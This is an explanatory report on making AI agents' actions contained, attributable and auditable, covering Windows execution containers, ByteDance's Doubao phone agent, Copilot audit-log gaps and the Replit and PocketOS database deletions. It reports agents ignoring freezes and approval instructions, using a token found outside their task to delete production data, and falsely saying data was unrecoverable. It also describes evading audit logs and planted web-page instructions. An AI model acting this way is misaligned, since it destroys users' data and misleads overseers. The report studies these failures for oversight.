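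Microsoft also plans an intermediate option, described in *Build and run agents locally on Windows*. A coding agent would run in the user's session, but its processes and access tokens could carry a tag that identifies them as the agent's. The agent would keep access to the developer's tools and settings, and an investigator could still distinguish its actions from the developer's. Because the tag would not reduce the agent's access, it could complement a container but not replace one.

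Even if these designs produced a perfect record on the PC, they would not correct the records kept by outside websites. An agent in its own session may still log in to a website with the user's password. The website receives no information about the agent's Windows account, so it will record the user. At the architecture firm, session isolation would have shown that the agent opened the spreadsheet, but the seller's log would still have recorded the cancellation as the manager's.

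### What had shipped by November 2026

Microsoft warned developers not to treat the early containers as a security boundary, which is a barrier that the maker undertakes to defend against attackers. In a review of the preview's published code, the security firm Origin quoted Microsoft's statement that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Origin described how the containers were built but did not test whether they could be breached. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, an entry on a personal technical site, adds that Microsoft called the default policies "overly permissive" and that developers could not yet block particular folders on Windows. The entry recommends treating MXC as a guardrail against accidents.

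Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October 2026, the day before general release, and by then MXC could enforce blocked folders on Windows. GitHub's documentation still described the protection for Copilot as a lighter form of isolation without a virtual machine. Microsoft had said in June that it was planning stronger protection with very small virtual machines, which rely on the processor's hardware to separate programs. It noted that language models were getting better at escaping from software containers.

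Microsoft was slower to make agents' actions attributable than to contain them. At general release, *Microsoft Execution Containers* still said that Windows would "soon" let Entra help distinguish an agent's activity from a user's. A year earlier, Microsoft had written that Entra support for agent accounts was "coming soon". The session containers announced in June gave agents a separate identity, but the first release supported only sessions without an interactive desktop. According to Microsoft's notes on the preview code, session containers also needed a test version of Windows, while process containers did not. Developers could therefore adopt process containers sooner and more easily, but these left agents under the user's account.

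This order matters because the containers were still immature. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* (2026) quotes an analyst who considered attribution the most important part of the design while the preview containers were not a security boundary. Because such a container may fail, the employer needs a reliable record of who got past it.

Containment also works only for agents whose developers adopt it. In *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, Millward (2026) listed OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Replit and the open-source agent OpenClaw among those that supported MXC in October. Anthropic's Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity were among those expected to add support later. An agent that does not request a container runs with its account's rights.

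At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced controls for employers that partly address this. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) explains how an administrator can use Intune, the company's service for managing work devices, to limit what any container may allow. The administrator marks folders as blocked, read-only or open for changes, and decides whether the agent gets network access. When an agent asks Windows for a container, Windows checks the request against these limits and refuses anything that exceeds them. The agent receives enough information to try again with a request for less access.

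The ceiling lets the employer overrule a developer who has asked for more access than the employer wants to give. At first it covered only process containers, and only agents that Microsoft's security software could identify, starting with the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and Codex. The new policy therefore did not give either of these agents a separate account.

A second control deals with agents the employer has not approved. If Intune finds a forbidden program on a PC, it can mark the PC as noncompliant, and the employer can then block that PC from company data until someone removes the program. Microsoft acknowledges large gaps. The control recognises installed programs, not agents as such, and in the preview administrators could not select editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm, a widely used source of software for developers. Coding agents often come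 in these forms. The control also cuts off the whole PC from company data, even when the agent is idle.

The features described in Microsoft's *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (2026) come closest to providing attribution. Agent 365 is Microsoft's product for keeping track of an organisation's agents, and customers had registered more than 50 million agents in it since May. Microsoft announced that identity and risk controls specific to agents on employees' PCs would help a security team restrict a risky agent while the employee kept their own access, which requires the system to distinguish the agent from the employee. Microsoft was also rolling out separate Entra identities, in preview, for agents on other companies' cloud platforms, such as Salesforce's and Google's, and expected to finish in December.

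Jeroen Burgerhout, an independent specialist in Microsoft's device management, was less enthusiastic about the announcements. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) found that almost everything announced for device management was still in preview, and that Microsoft's summary didn't explain how agents are discovered or what counts as one. He liked a mode, already generally available, that lets administrators watch what an agent does before they enforce any limits. This seems the most useful feature for an ordinary company at the moment, because few administrators could say in advance which files a coding agent needs.

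The research firm Forrester had raised a related doubt in June. Its *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) welcomed detailed access controls in the operating system but found it unclear how well users would apply them. Least privilege takes work because someone has to decide what access each task needs and revise that decision when the task changes, and a person in a hurry will grant access to the whole Documents folder instead.

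Microsoft already sells a cleaner separation to companies that can pay for it. Windows 365 for Agents, generally available since 2026, gives each agent a PC in Microsoft's cloud, away from the employee's machine. The agent signs in with its own Entra account, according to Microsoft's *security overview* of the product. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview in which such agents can also use programs on a company's own servers under their own identities. This works well for an agent that processes invoices all day, but is less suitable for an assistant meant to work with the files and programs a person already has open.

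### The Doubao phone

While Microsoft was moving agents out of the user's session, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built one that worked inside it. On 1 December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. The assistant read the screen and tapped on it much as a person would. If a user asked for the best price on a product, it would open one shopping app after another, search each one and compare the results.

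The assistant did this with an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program send taps and keystrokes to any other app. Android normally keeps apps separate and reserves this permission for software that carries the phone maker's digital signature. An app from a store cannot obtain it, even if the user agrees. ByteDance could obtain it because it was working with ZTE. ByteDance said that the assistant acted only with the user's authorisation and handed control back for sensitive steps such as payments.

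The companies behind the other apps had not agreed to let the assistant operate them. Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out or warned of an unusual login. Users of Alipay, the shopping app Taobao and some banking apps reported similar problems. Tencent said that it had taken no special measures and that the assistant had probably triggered existing security checks. ByteDance disabled the assistant's use of WeChat. On 5 December it announced further limits on using the assistant in banking and payment apps, in some games, and to collect rewards that apps offer to active users.

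Tencent's explanation is plausible, because criminals who take over a phone remotely also use simulated taps, and a payment app should protect its customers against them. The companies also had commercial reasons to object, as Amazon did with Comet. An assistant that compares prices across apps makes customers less dependent on any one app, and ByteDance competes with several of these companies in shopping and advertising.

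As with Comet, the taps came from the customer's own device and account. The phone's system could identify the assistant as their source, but the shop could only guess. ByteDance's permission thus let the assistant do more without giving it an identity that other companies could check. Microsoft's session isolation instead gives the agent an identity on the PC but takes away its control of the user's desktop.

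### Consent from both the user and the app

The dispute drew attention in China to a proposal called dual authorisation, under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the app it operates. The idea has a precedent in a 2016 ruling by the Beijing Intellectual Property Court for the social network Sina Weibo against Maimai, a professional networking app that had collected Weibo users' data. The court set out three consents for data shared through a platform's programming interface: the user agrees that the platform may hold the data, the platform agrees to share it, and the user agrees again to the new recipient's use of it.

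Requiring the second consent would probably change how phone agents work. An app that accepts agents could offer them a programming interface with a fixed set of functions, such as searching for a product or placing an order. The agent would identify itself when calling a function, and the app could log both the agent and the customer. The app could also allow searches but require the customer to confirm orders personally. Each of these steps is harder when the app receives only taps on a screen.

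The drawback of requiring each app's consent is that any app's owner could block an agent. The owner of a dominant shopping app could admit its own assistant and refuse all others, and users would have no say, even over tasks they could do by hand in a minute. If the requirement covered all software that reads the screen and presses buttons for the user, it would harm people who rely on such software because of a disability, unless it made an exception.

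By contrast, in the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Comet case, the customer's permission was enough to defeat the hacking claim. Dual authorisation would have required Amazon's permission as well, giving it the veto it wanted.

Chinese law gives the apps some support. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, forbids a business to use improper means, including getting around technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. An assistant that kept operating an app after the app had blocked it might fall under this rule. The case would be weaker if the assistant only displayed what users could already see, because the app would then have to show what data its competitor had taken and what harm that had caused.

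The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also requires a company that relies on consent to process sensitive information, such as financial account details, to obtain the individual's specific consent. A general agreement to use an assistant may therefore not be enough. A phone screen also shows information about other people. If a user asks the assistant to find an address in a chat, the assistant may read a friend's messages about an illness while searching. Dual authorisation would require consent from the user and the messaging app, but not from the friend.

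## File reads missing from Microsoft 365 Copilot's log, and what a sufficient record contains

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, has its own type of entry in a company's audit log, which security staff use to find out who did what. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the entry lists the file and shows that Copilot read it on the employee's behalf. The company can therefore tell whether Copilot or the employee opened the file, which was still difficult for many agents on a Windows PC. Until August 2025, however, Copilot could summarise a file without the file appearing in the log.

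Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed the gap on 4 July 2025. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that anyone could produce it by asking Copilot not to link to the file it summarised. He found the gap by accident while testing a product that used Copilot's log entries, which proved unreliable, so he believes that ordinary users also caused gaps unintentionally.

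Korman describes the resulting log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports more precisely that the log still contained an event for the conversation, but without the file's name. If an employee about to join a competitor asked Copilot to summarise the client list and three bids, each time without a link, the company would later find four conversations under the employee's name and nothing to connect them with those files. The flaw did not let anyone read more than before, because Copilot can open only what the signed-in user may open.

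### Microsoft's response

Korman reported the flaw immediately. On 7 July Microsoft said on its tracking page that it was reproducing the problem, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August.

Microsoft did not give the flaw a CVE number, which would have entered it in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. It first told Korman that it issued these numbers only when customers had to act. When he pointed out that its own policy differed, it answered that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". heise's *AI assistant* notes that Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Korman accepts that the refusal fitted the policy, but he disagrees with the policy.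 On 14 August Microsoft told him that it also had no plans to inform customers.

Customers could hardly have discovered the problem from their own logs. Copilot can answer many questions without opening a file, so an entry that names no file looks normal. According to heise, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had shown the gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, before Korman's report. A hospital that checked a year of entries to see who had read a patient's file could have missed some of the reads.

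Microsoft had a reason to keep quiet until the fix was ready on 17 August, since an announcement would have shown dishonest employees how to keep file reads out of the log. After that date, the reason no longer applied. Customers had nothing to install, but if told, they could have treated older entries with more caution, especially in investigations that relied on the absence of a file name. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix with a similar request and found the files in the log. Nothing in its account or Korman's suggests that Microsoft repaired the old entries.

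A second gap soon followed in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found four kinds of administrative change that left no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off the record of its conversations, published the new version and then extracted company data through it as an anonymous visitor. The log would not have contained the changes or the conversations.

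Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. In November Datadog found two of them missing again, and in March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not replicate the problem. Datadog had discovered the gap by carrying out each documented action, waiting 24 hours and searching the log for the resulting entry. Any customer can repeat this test.

### Five questions for a log

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a more general way to judge whether a log is sufficient. They call a system auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct what it did, check its actions against a rule and establish who was responsible. Without that evidence, they argue, nobody can hold anyone accountable for an agent's actions, even if the model behaved perfectly.

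The framework starts from the verdict an auditor has to reach, written as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*). Here *s* is the action in question, *c* is its context, *ν* is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated rule, *r* is the component or chain of people and components responsible, and *σ* is whatever protects the record from later changes. Each part requires its own kind of evidence, so the framework has five dimensions.

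In an invented example of how the measurements work, the architecture firm lets an agent send payment reminders, and one run includes ten actions that matter under the firm's rules. The agent searches the accounts once for overdue invoices and opens three client files. The manager approves two draft emails. The agent sends both and updates the two clients' records.

The log contains eight of the ten actions. Both approvals are missing because the software logs only tool calls, and the manager approved the drafts by clicking a button. The three entries for the client files don't identify the files, because they lack the arguments (the details that the model supplies with a tool call).

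Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, which here is 8 / 10 = 0.8. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary details recorded for each logged action. Suppose that reconstructing an action takes four details: the tool, the arguments, the time and whether the call succeeded. Five entries have all four details and the other three lack one, so fidelity is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.75) / 8, or about 0.91.

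A fidelity of 0.91 is worse than it sounds because the measure gives every detail the same weight, and a missing file name usually matters more than a missing time. Without the file name, the firm cannot tell a client whether the agent opened a confidential file.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metrics | Result for the reminder agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage; record fidelity | 0.8; about 0.91 |
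| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases observed; amount of activity missing | 3 of 4 phases; 2 actions missing |
| Policy checkability | Can the log settle whether the agent followed the rules? | Share of rules that the log can decide | 1 of 2 rules |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered | 0 of 10; 1.6 links |
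| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 | Level 0 |

The second row divides the run into four phases: gathering information, approval, sending and updating. The log omits the whole approval phase. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a person's approval for the second attempt. If the log shows only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell a routine message from an attempt to get around the check.

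For the fourth row, the full chain behind each tool call has three links: the tool, the agent and the manager who started the run. The log records the tool and the agent's service account but never the manager, so no chain is complete. It has two links for each of the eight logged actions and none for the two approvals, an average of 16 / 10 = 1.6.

Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable only if each of these measures, except average chain length, reaches a minimum the organisation has set. They give no guidance on where to set the minimums, which will presumably be much higher for a hospital than for an office that sends payment reminders.

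The measures also depend on knowing what happened. The firm's auditor sees eight actions and cannot know that there were ten. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for phases, where a log may not distinguish an approval that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that systems could mark the start and end of each phase. Without such markers, coverage is easiest to measure in a test such as Datadog's, where the tester knows which actions to look for.

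### One missing detail can make a rule impossible to check

Under the firm's two rules, the agent may send at most five emails in a run and must get approval before sending each one. The log shows two emails, so the agent followed the first rule.

To decide the second, an auditor needs to know when each email went out and whether and when someone approved it. The approvals are missing from the record, so the auditor cannot conclude that the agent complied. Concluding that it broke the rule would also be wrong, because the manager did approve both emails. Nian and colleagues give such cases a third result, undecidable (⊥).

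The paper states the general proposition that a rule is undecidable if any detail needed to decide it is absent from every log entry that could bear on it. This follows because the only details available are those in the relevant entries, and even combined, these entries lack one that the decision requires.

Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice because extra entries of the same kind do not help. The firm could log the full text of ten thousand emails and the exact second each was sent, and still be unable to tell whether anyone had approved them. A company therefore has to write its rules before it decides what to log.

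The proposition covers only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded details, such as "Emails need prior approval." It does not cover a rule like "Emails must not reveal anything that could identify a client," because someone has to judge what the text would reveal to a particular reader. Many of the rules that companies care about require this kind of judgment, and the framework does not yet include a way to check from a log whether they were followed.

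### Tamper-evident logs

Even a complete log is weak evidence if someone can edit it unnoticed. *Auditable Agents* ranks the protection on four levels:

- **Level 0:** nothing reveals a change. An ordinary database table that an administrator can edit belongs here.
- **Level 1, append-only:** the system accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder the old ones.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** each entry contains a hash of the one before it.
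- **Level 3, signed:** a digital signature also lets an outsider check the entries without having to trust the system that produced them.

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a piece of data. Changing even one letter of the data produces a completely different hash. Suppose the firm's log is hash-chained, meaning each entry stores the hash of the one before it, and an administrator edits the fourth entry to hide which client received an email. The hash of the edited entry will no longer match the copy stored in the fifth, so anyone who checks the chain will notice the change.

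The administrator could try to hide this by recomputing the hashes for the fifth entry and all later ones, which is quick for someone who controls the whole log. A signature prevents this if the administrator lacks the key needed to sign the new entries.

A firm that exports an editable log after an incident and then signs it can show only that nobody has changed the log since signing it. A signature also doesn't show that a log is accurate, because software can sign false or incomplete entries.

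### The five questions applied to Copilot

Whether Copilot's log failed on coverage or fidelity depends on what counts as an action. If the action is the conversation, the log failed on fidelity, because it recorded the conversation but omitted an essential detail. If the action is the file read, the log failed on coverage, because it missed the read entirely. A company that counted conversations could have measured perfect coverage while the flaw was active, so the unit has to match the rules, which for confidential files means counting file reads.

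The log was more complete on responsibility. According to Microsoft, a Copilot entry records the user, the time, the application, and the name and version of any custom agent involved. The company would therefore have known who was talking to Copilot. It would have known less about the context, because the entry identifies the user's message and Copilot's reply by number but omits their text.

The missing file name was most damaging to policy checks. If the log does not record which files Copilot read, an auditor cannot check compliance with a rule that only the personnel department may read salary files. This is an example of Nian and colleagues' proposition in a commercial product. The auditor also did not know the detail was missing, because an entry with an empty list of files looked like proof that Copilot had opened none.

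Stronger protection against tampering would not have helped, because nobody had altered the log. Hashes and signatures would have preserved the incomplete entries as Copilot wrote them, and might have given customers more confidence in them. Datadog's discovery points to a different weakness, which is that if someone can switch off a log without leaving a trace, a company can lose evidence even when it protects every entry it has.

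### The privacy cost of a fuller log

Microsoft leaves the full text of conversations out of the audit log, and there are good reasons to do so. Employees ask Copilot about illnesses, dismissals and unfinished deals. *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, by the software company Splunk, warns that showing such data to every administrator with access to the log would be a major privacy violation. An attacker who took over one administrator's account could also collect all of it from the log.

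Office 365 for IT Pros retrieved the text from compliance records in the user's mailbox, where an investigator can examine it separately. This division seems sensible because staff who review sign-ins every day rarely need to read conversations.

Even a list of file names can create legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's concern that the other side in a lawsuit could demand every file Copilot had consulted for a user, arguing that it might be relevant. Copilot may open a file only briefly while looking for an answer, so the demand could include documents the user never saw.

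Nian and colleagues reply that privacy is a reason to design logs better, not to do without them. They suggest recording selectively, removing sensitive passages, encrypting entries or storing hashes in place of content. The architecture firm could log only a hash of each reminder email and keep the email in a folder that few people can open. If a client later disputed the wording, the firm could hash the stored email again and compare the result with the log to show that this was the email the agent had sent.

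But the hash would not help anyone find out whether the email contained something it should not have, unless the firm had kept the text. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which of these methods leave enough evidence for an audit. Their proposition helps somewhat, because it lets a firm leave out details that none of its rules requires. But serious incidents often raise questions that nobody had thought to write a rule about. The firm that lost its bookkeeping program had no rule on annual software, and a log designed around its rules might have left out the sign-in dates the agent relied on.

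Short retention periods involve the same trade-off. Microsoft keeps audit records of conversations with other companies' AI applications for 180 days under its pay-as-you-go plan. If an agent cancels a program in September and the bookkeeper notices in April, those records will be gone. Some laws also require companies to keep certain logs, which limits how much they can delete to protect privacy.

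### Evidence that better logging is possible

*Auditable Agents* supports its argument with three sets of results, one for each of three stages. Developers can look for weaknesses before an agent goes into use, software can check and record the agent's actions while it runs, and investigators can reconstruct those actions afterwards. Reconstruction is the most limited because investigators can't recover details that left no trace.

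For the first stage, Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit, a program that checks source code for insecure patterns without running it. It reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that don't check what the model sends them. An attacker who can manipulate such a tool may also be able to make its records unreliable.

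The scan counted security weaknesses, not missing log entries, so it is only indirect evidence about logging. Some of the findings may also be false alarms. Agent Audit rated only 134 of them in its highest confidence category. In a separate scan of the open-source assistant OpenClaw with a later version of Agent Audit, an automatic review dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mainly because the program had flagged powers that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. The first scan makes it plausible that many open-source agents are hard to audit, but it does not show how many.

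The results for the second stage are stronger. Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, sits between the model and its tools. When the model requests a tool call, Aegis extracts the text from the arguments, checks it for signs of danger and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review, and writes a hash-chained, signed entry in each case.

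Across 1,000 consecutive calls, this took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. This undercuts the argument that protected logs make agents too slow. It also weakens the suggestion that companies should concentrate on blocking harmful actions and worry less about records, because the same checkpoint can block actions and record them.

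Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Those attacks were known examples, and a determined attacker would look for others. The false alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. In a run of 300 harmless calls, Aegis would add about two and a half seconds but wrongly flag three or four calls, and someone might have to look at each. Its records also identify the program that made the call more reliably than they identify the person or agent that first asked for the work.

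The third set of results concerns cases where the logs have disappeared. For example, several agents may work on a report together, and someone then copies the text into an email with no record of which agent wrote what. Nian and colleagues tested implicit execution tracing, which uses a secret key to slightly alter each agent's choice of words. The changes form a statistical pattern that an auditor with access to the registry of keys can use to work out which agent wrote each passage.

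In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5% on attribution by agent, while the comparison methods scored 0% to 4.2%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods' low scores suggest that the test was harder than a simple guess, but the result is still too weak to justify blaming a particular agent.

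The pattern also has to be in the text from the beginning, so the method does not work for agents that nobody prepared for it. It cannot show what an agent did outside the text, such as deleting a file, or prove that anyone approved a recovered passage.

*Auditable Agents* acknowledges that all three tools come from the researchers' own group. The tests covered only open-source software, and nobody has yet used the framework to audit a working system from beginning to end. Even so, the timing results make it hard to cite speed as a reason for a product to keep no protected record of its agent's actions.

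### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this chain of thought seems the obvious place to find out why an agent did something. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, call for audit logs that cover everything from an agent's reasoning to its actions. The framework from Nian and colleagues requires a record of the actions that matter under the rules, but not of every internal state of the model.

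The more modest requirement is safer, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the example of a misleading hint in a question, which changes the model's answer even though the written reasoning shows no sign of its influence. In faithful reasoning, information from the question reaches the answer through the written steps, but in this example some of it bypasses them.

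An agent could likewise leave out an injected instruction, such as the hidden line in a billing page that tells it to cancel a competitor's program. It might record only that nobody had signed in for 90 days. That would be true and sound like a sufficient reason, so the firm would have no cause to examine the page.

Changing an agent's reasoning can show whether its answer depends on that reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a test in which an agent was forced to begin with the premise that humans do not cause climate change. Its final answer was almost the same as before. Anyone who had read the reasoning as the cause of the answer would have been mistaken, although the model was arguably right to ignore a false premise.

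The written reasoning can still be useful despite these failures. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises earlier research in which faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A good result on mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence that an agent managing subscriptions reports its reasoning faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adds that a text can help detect a problem without explaining it. In one experiment, a monitor correctly recognised when an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, although seven analyses of the model's internal workings failed to isolate a compact cause.

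Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. One test measured how much models can do without writing out any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about six. A model that can do this much without writing out its steps can make more of an agent's choices without leaving any text about them.

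Investigators can often do without a record of the model's reasoning. For example, they can tell whether an email was approved before it was sent from the records of the approval and the sending. The reasoning becomes important when the firm wants to know whether a mistake came from its own vague instruction, a hidden line in a web page or the model's poor judgement.

To find out whether the suspicious line affected the model's behavior, an investigator could give the model the same instruction and page again, with and without the line, and compare what it does. This would take many repetitions because models do not always respond in the same way. It would also require an exact copy of the model's original input and access to the same model version. Copilot's audit entries can include the model's name and version, but a company that has kept only the agent's explanation cannot run the test.

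## Deleted databases and the limits of human approval

An agent's explanation can also mislead the person who has to repair the damage. In July 2025 a coding agent used by SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, deleted its production database, the live one that an application's users depend on. The agent then wrongly told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and had told the agent to ask for permission, but neither step prevented the deletion.

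### The Replit deletion

Lemkin was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr's own account, he had been working on it for nine days, and its database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

A project file called replit.md contained instructions for the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent still ran `npm run db:push`, which developers typically use to update a database's structure. It later wrote that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty.

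At the time, Replit used the same database for development and live data, so an agent that could change test data could also change customers' data. SaaStr writes that it had never expected this. Neither the freeze nor the project file reduced the agent's access.

After the deletion, the agent claimed that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and wrote on 19 July that it had worked. Replit's introductory documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of deception but says that it had no access to this documentation. The model may have produced a plausible answer about a feature it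 had no information on. SaaStr says the answer nearly prevented the recovery.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", as Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. Within three days he announced separate databases for development and production, a better rollback function and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Separating the databases matters most because it would have protected the live data whatever the agent did. Replit's agent now reads production data through a read-only copy.

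In SaaStr's view, the repairs did not give users a way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin had tried to impose one again on 20 July, and the agent broke that freeze too. Accounts differ on the context of his often-quoted eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr connects them with code changes during freezes, while The Register quotes them after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. The warnings are therefore poor evidence that the agent ignored eleven orders not to delete anything.

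### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented comparable case of 2026 happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to 24 April. PocketOS was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when some login details did not match.

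The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume (the storage that holds a database) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It needed an API token, a secret code that lets a program give commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. A single request then deleted the production database in nine seconds, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

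PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars the rental firms no longer had any record of. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

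Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete databases. He also says customers could not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, but he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious.

A token that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. Narrower tokens like this limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab does not say that they also limit what it can do there. If Crane needed to manage the live service's web addresses, even the narrowest suitable token might have let a program delete that service's database.

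Railway gave customers 48 hours to change their minds after deleting a volume on its website, but it carried out deletion requests from programs at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and also delayed the deletion of backups.

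### A written instruction is not an access limit

Both companies had given their agents written rules. The PocketOS agent was told not to guess, and not to run destructive commands in Git, the system developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a database volume is not a Git command, so the model would have had to infer that the purpose of the second rule also applied. Lemkin's instruction to ask before every change was much clearer, but his agent still did not follow it.

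Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or exposed files, or could have done so. In 56 of them, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes the agent ignored an instruction it still had, but in 28 cases software had removed the instruction from the model's input while shortening a long history. A more obedient model would not solve that problem, because it would not receive the instruction either.

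An access limit still applies in that case. With a separate database or a staging-only token, the same bad decision would have produced an error message, much as a Windows container blocks changes to a forbidden file.

Access limits can fail too. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in the program around the model contributed to the failure in 218 of the reports, compared with 168 for the model's own mistakes. In 77 reports, the limits covered the agent's file tools but not the commands it could run, which shows that a limit has to cover every route to the data. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so these counts are a poor guide to how often agents cause damage.

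Newer models still need such limits. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database that backups could only partly restore, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

### What the agent's confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane published the answer as a confession and treated it as proof of what had gone wrong.

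Parts of the model's explanation can be checked. The rules were in PocketOS's project settings and, according to Crane, in Cursor's own instructions to the model, and the request went through Railway's systems. The guess is harder to verify because the model described it only after the outcome was known and Crane had asked for a reason. That account may be accurate, but the facts would also fit if the model had never considered which environment the volume belonged to. The token and the missing delay are a more reliable basis for deciding what to repair.

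The Replit agent's claim about recovery was easier to test, and it was false. Zhong and colleagues found similar problems in other cases. Where a report described the agent's reaction to the damage, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, and 11% made false statements, such as inventing test results. Lemkin told Nolan that he would now challenge an agent's claim that it had deleted a database. That means looking at the database and asking the hosting company what it can restore.

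### What an approval prompt would have shown

Nobody approved either deletion. On Replit, the requirement to ask for approval was only an instruction, so the agent could disregard it along with the freeze. Requiring approval can prevent an action only if software stops the agent until a person answers.

Even then, the person has to understand what they are being asked to approve. A prompt showing Lemkin the command `npm run db:push` would not have mentioned deletion. Crane might have seen a request to delete a volume identified by a string of letters and digits, during a task he believed was confined to staging. Zhong and colleagues describe the same weakness in coding agents' prompts, which show the command but not its effects. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of their reports, and automatic approval in 80.

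Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, for example by having a person type the volume's name. This would probably have helped at PocketOS, provided the name made clear that the volume held live data.

### How people supervise Claude Code

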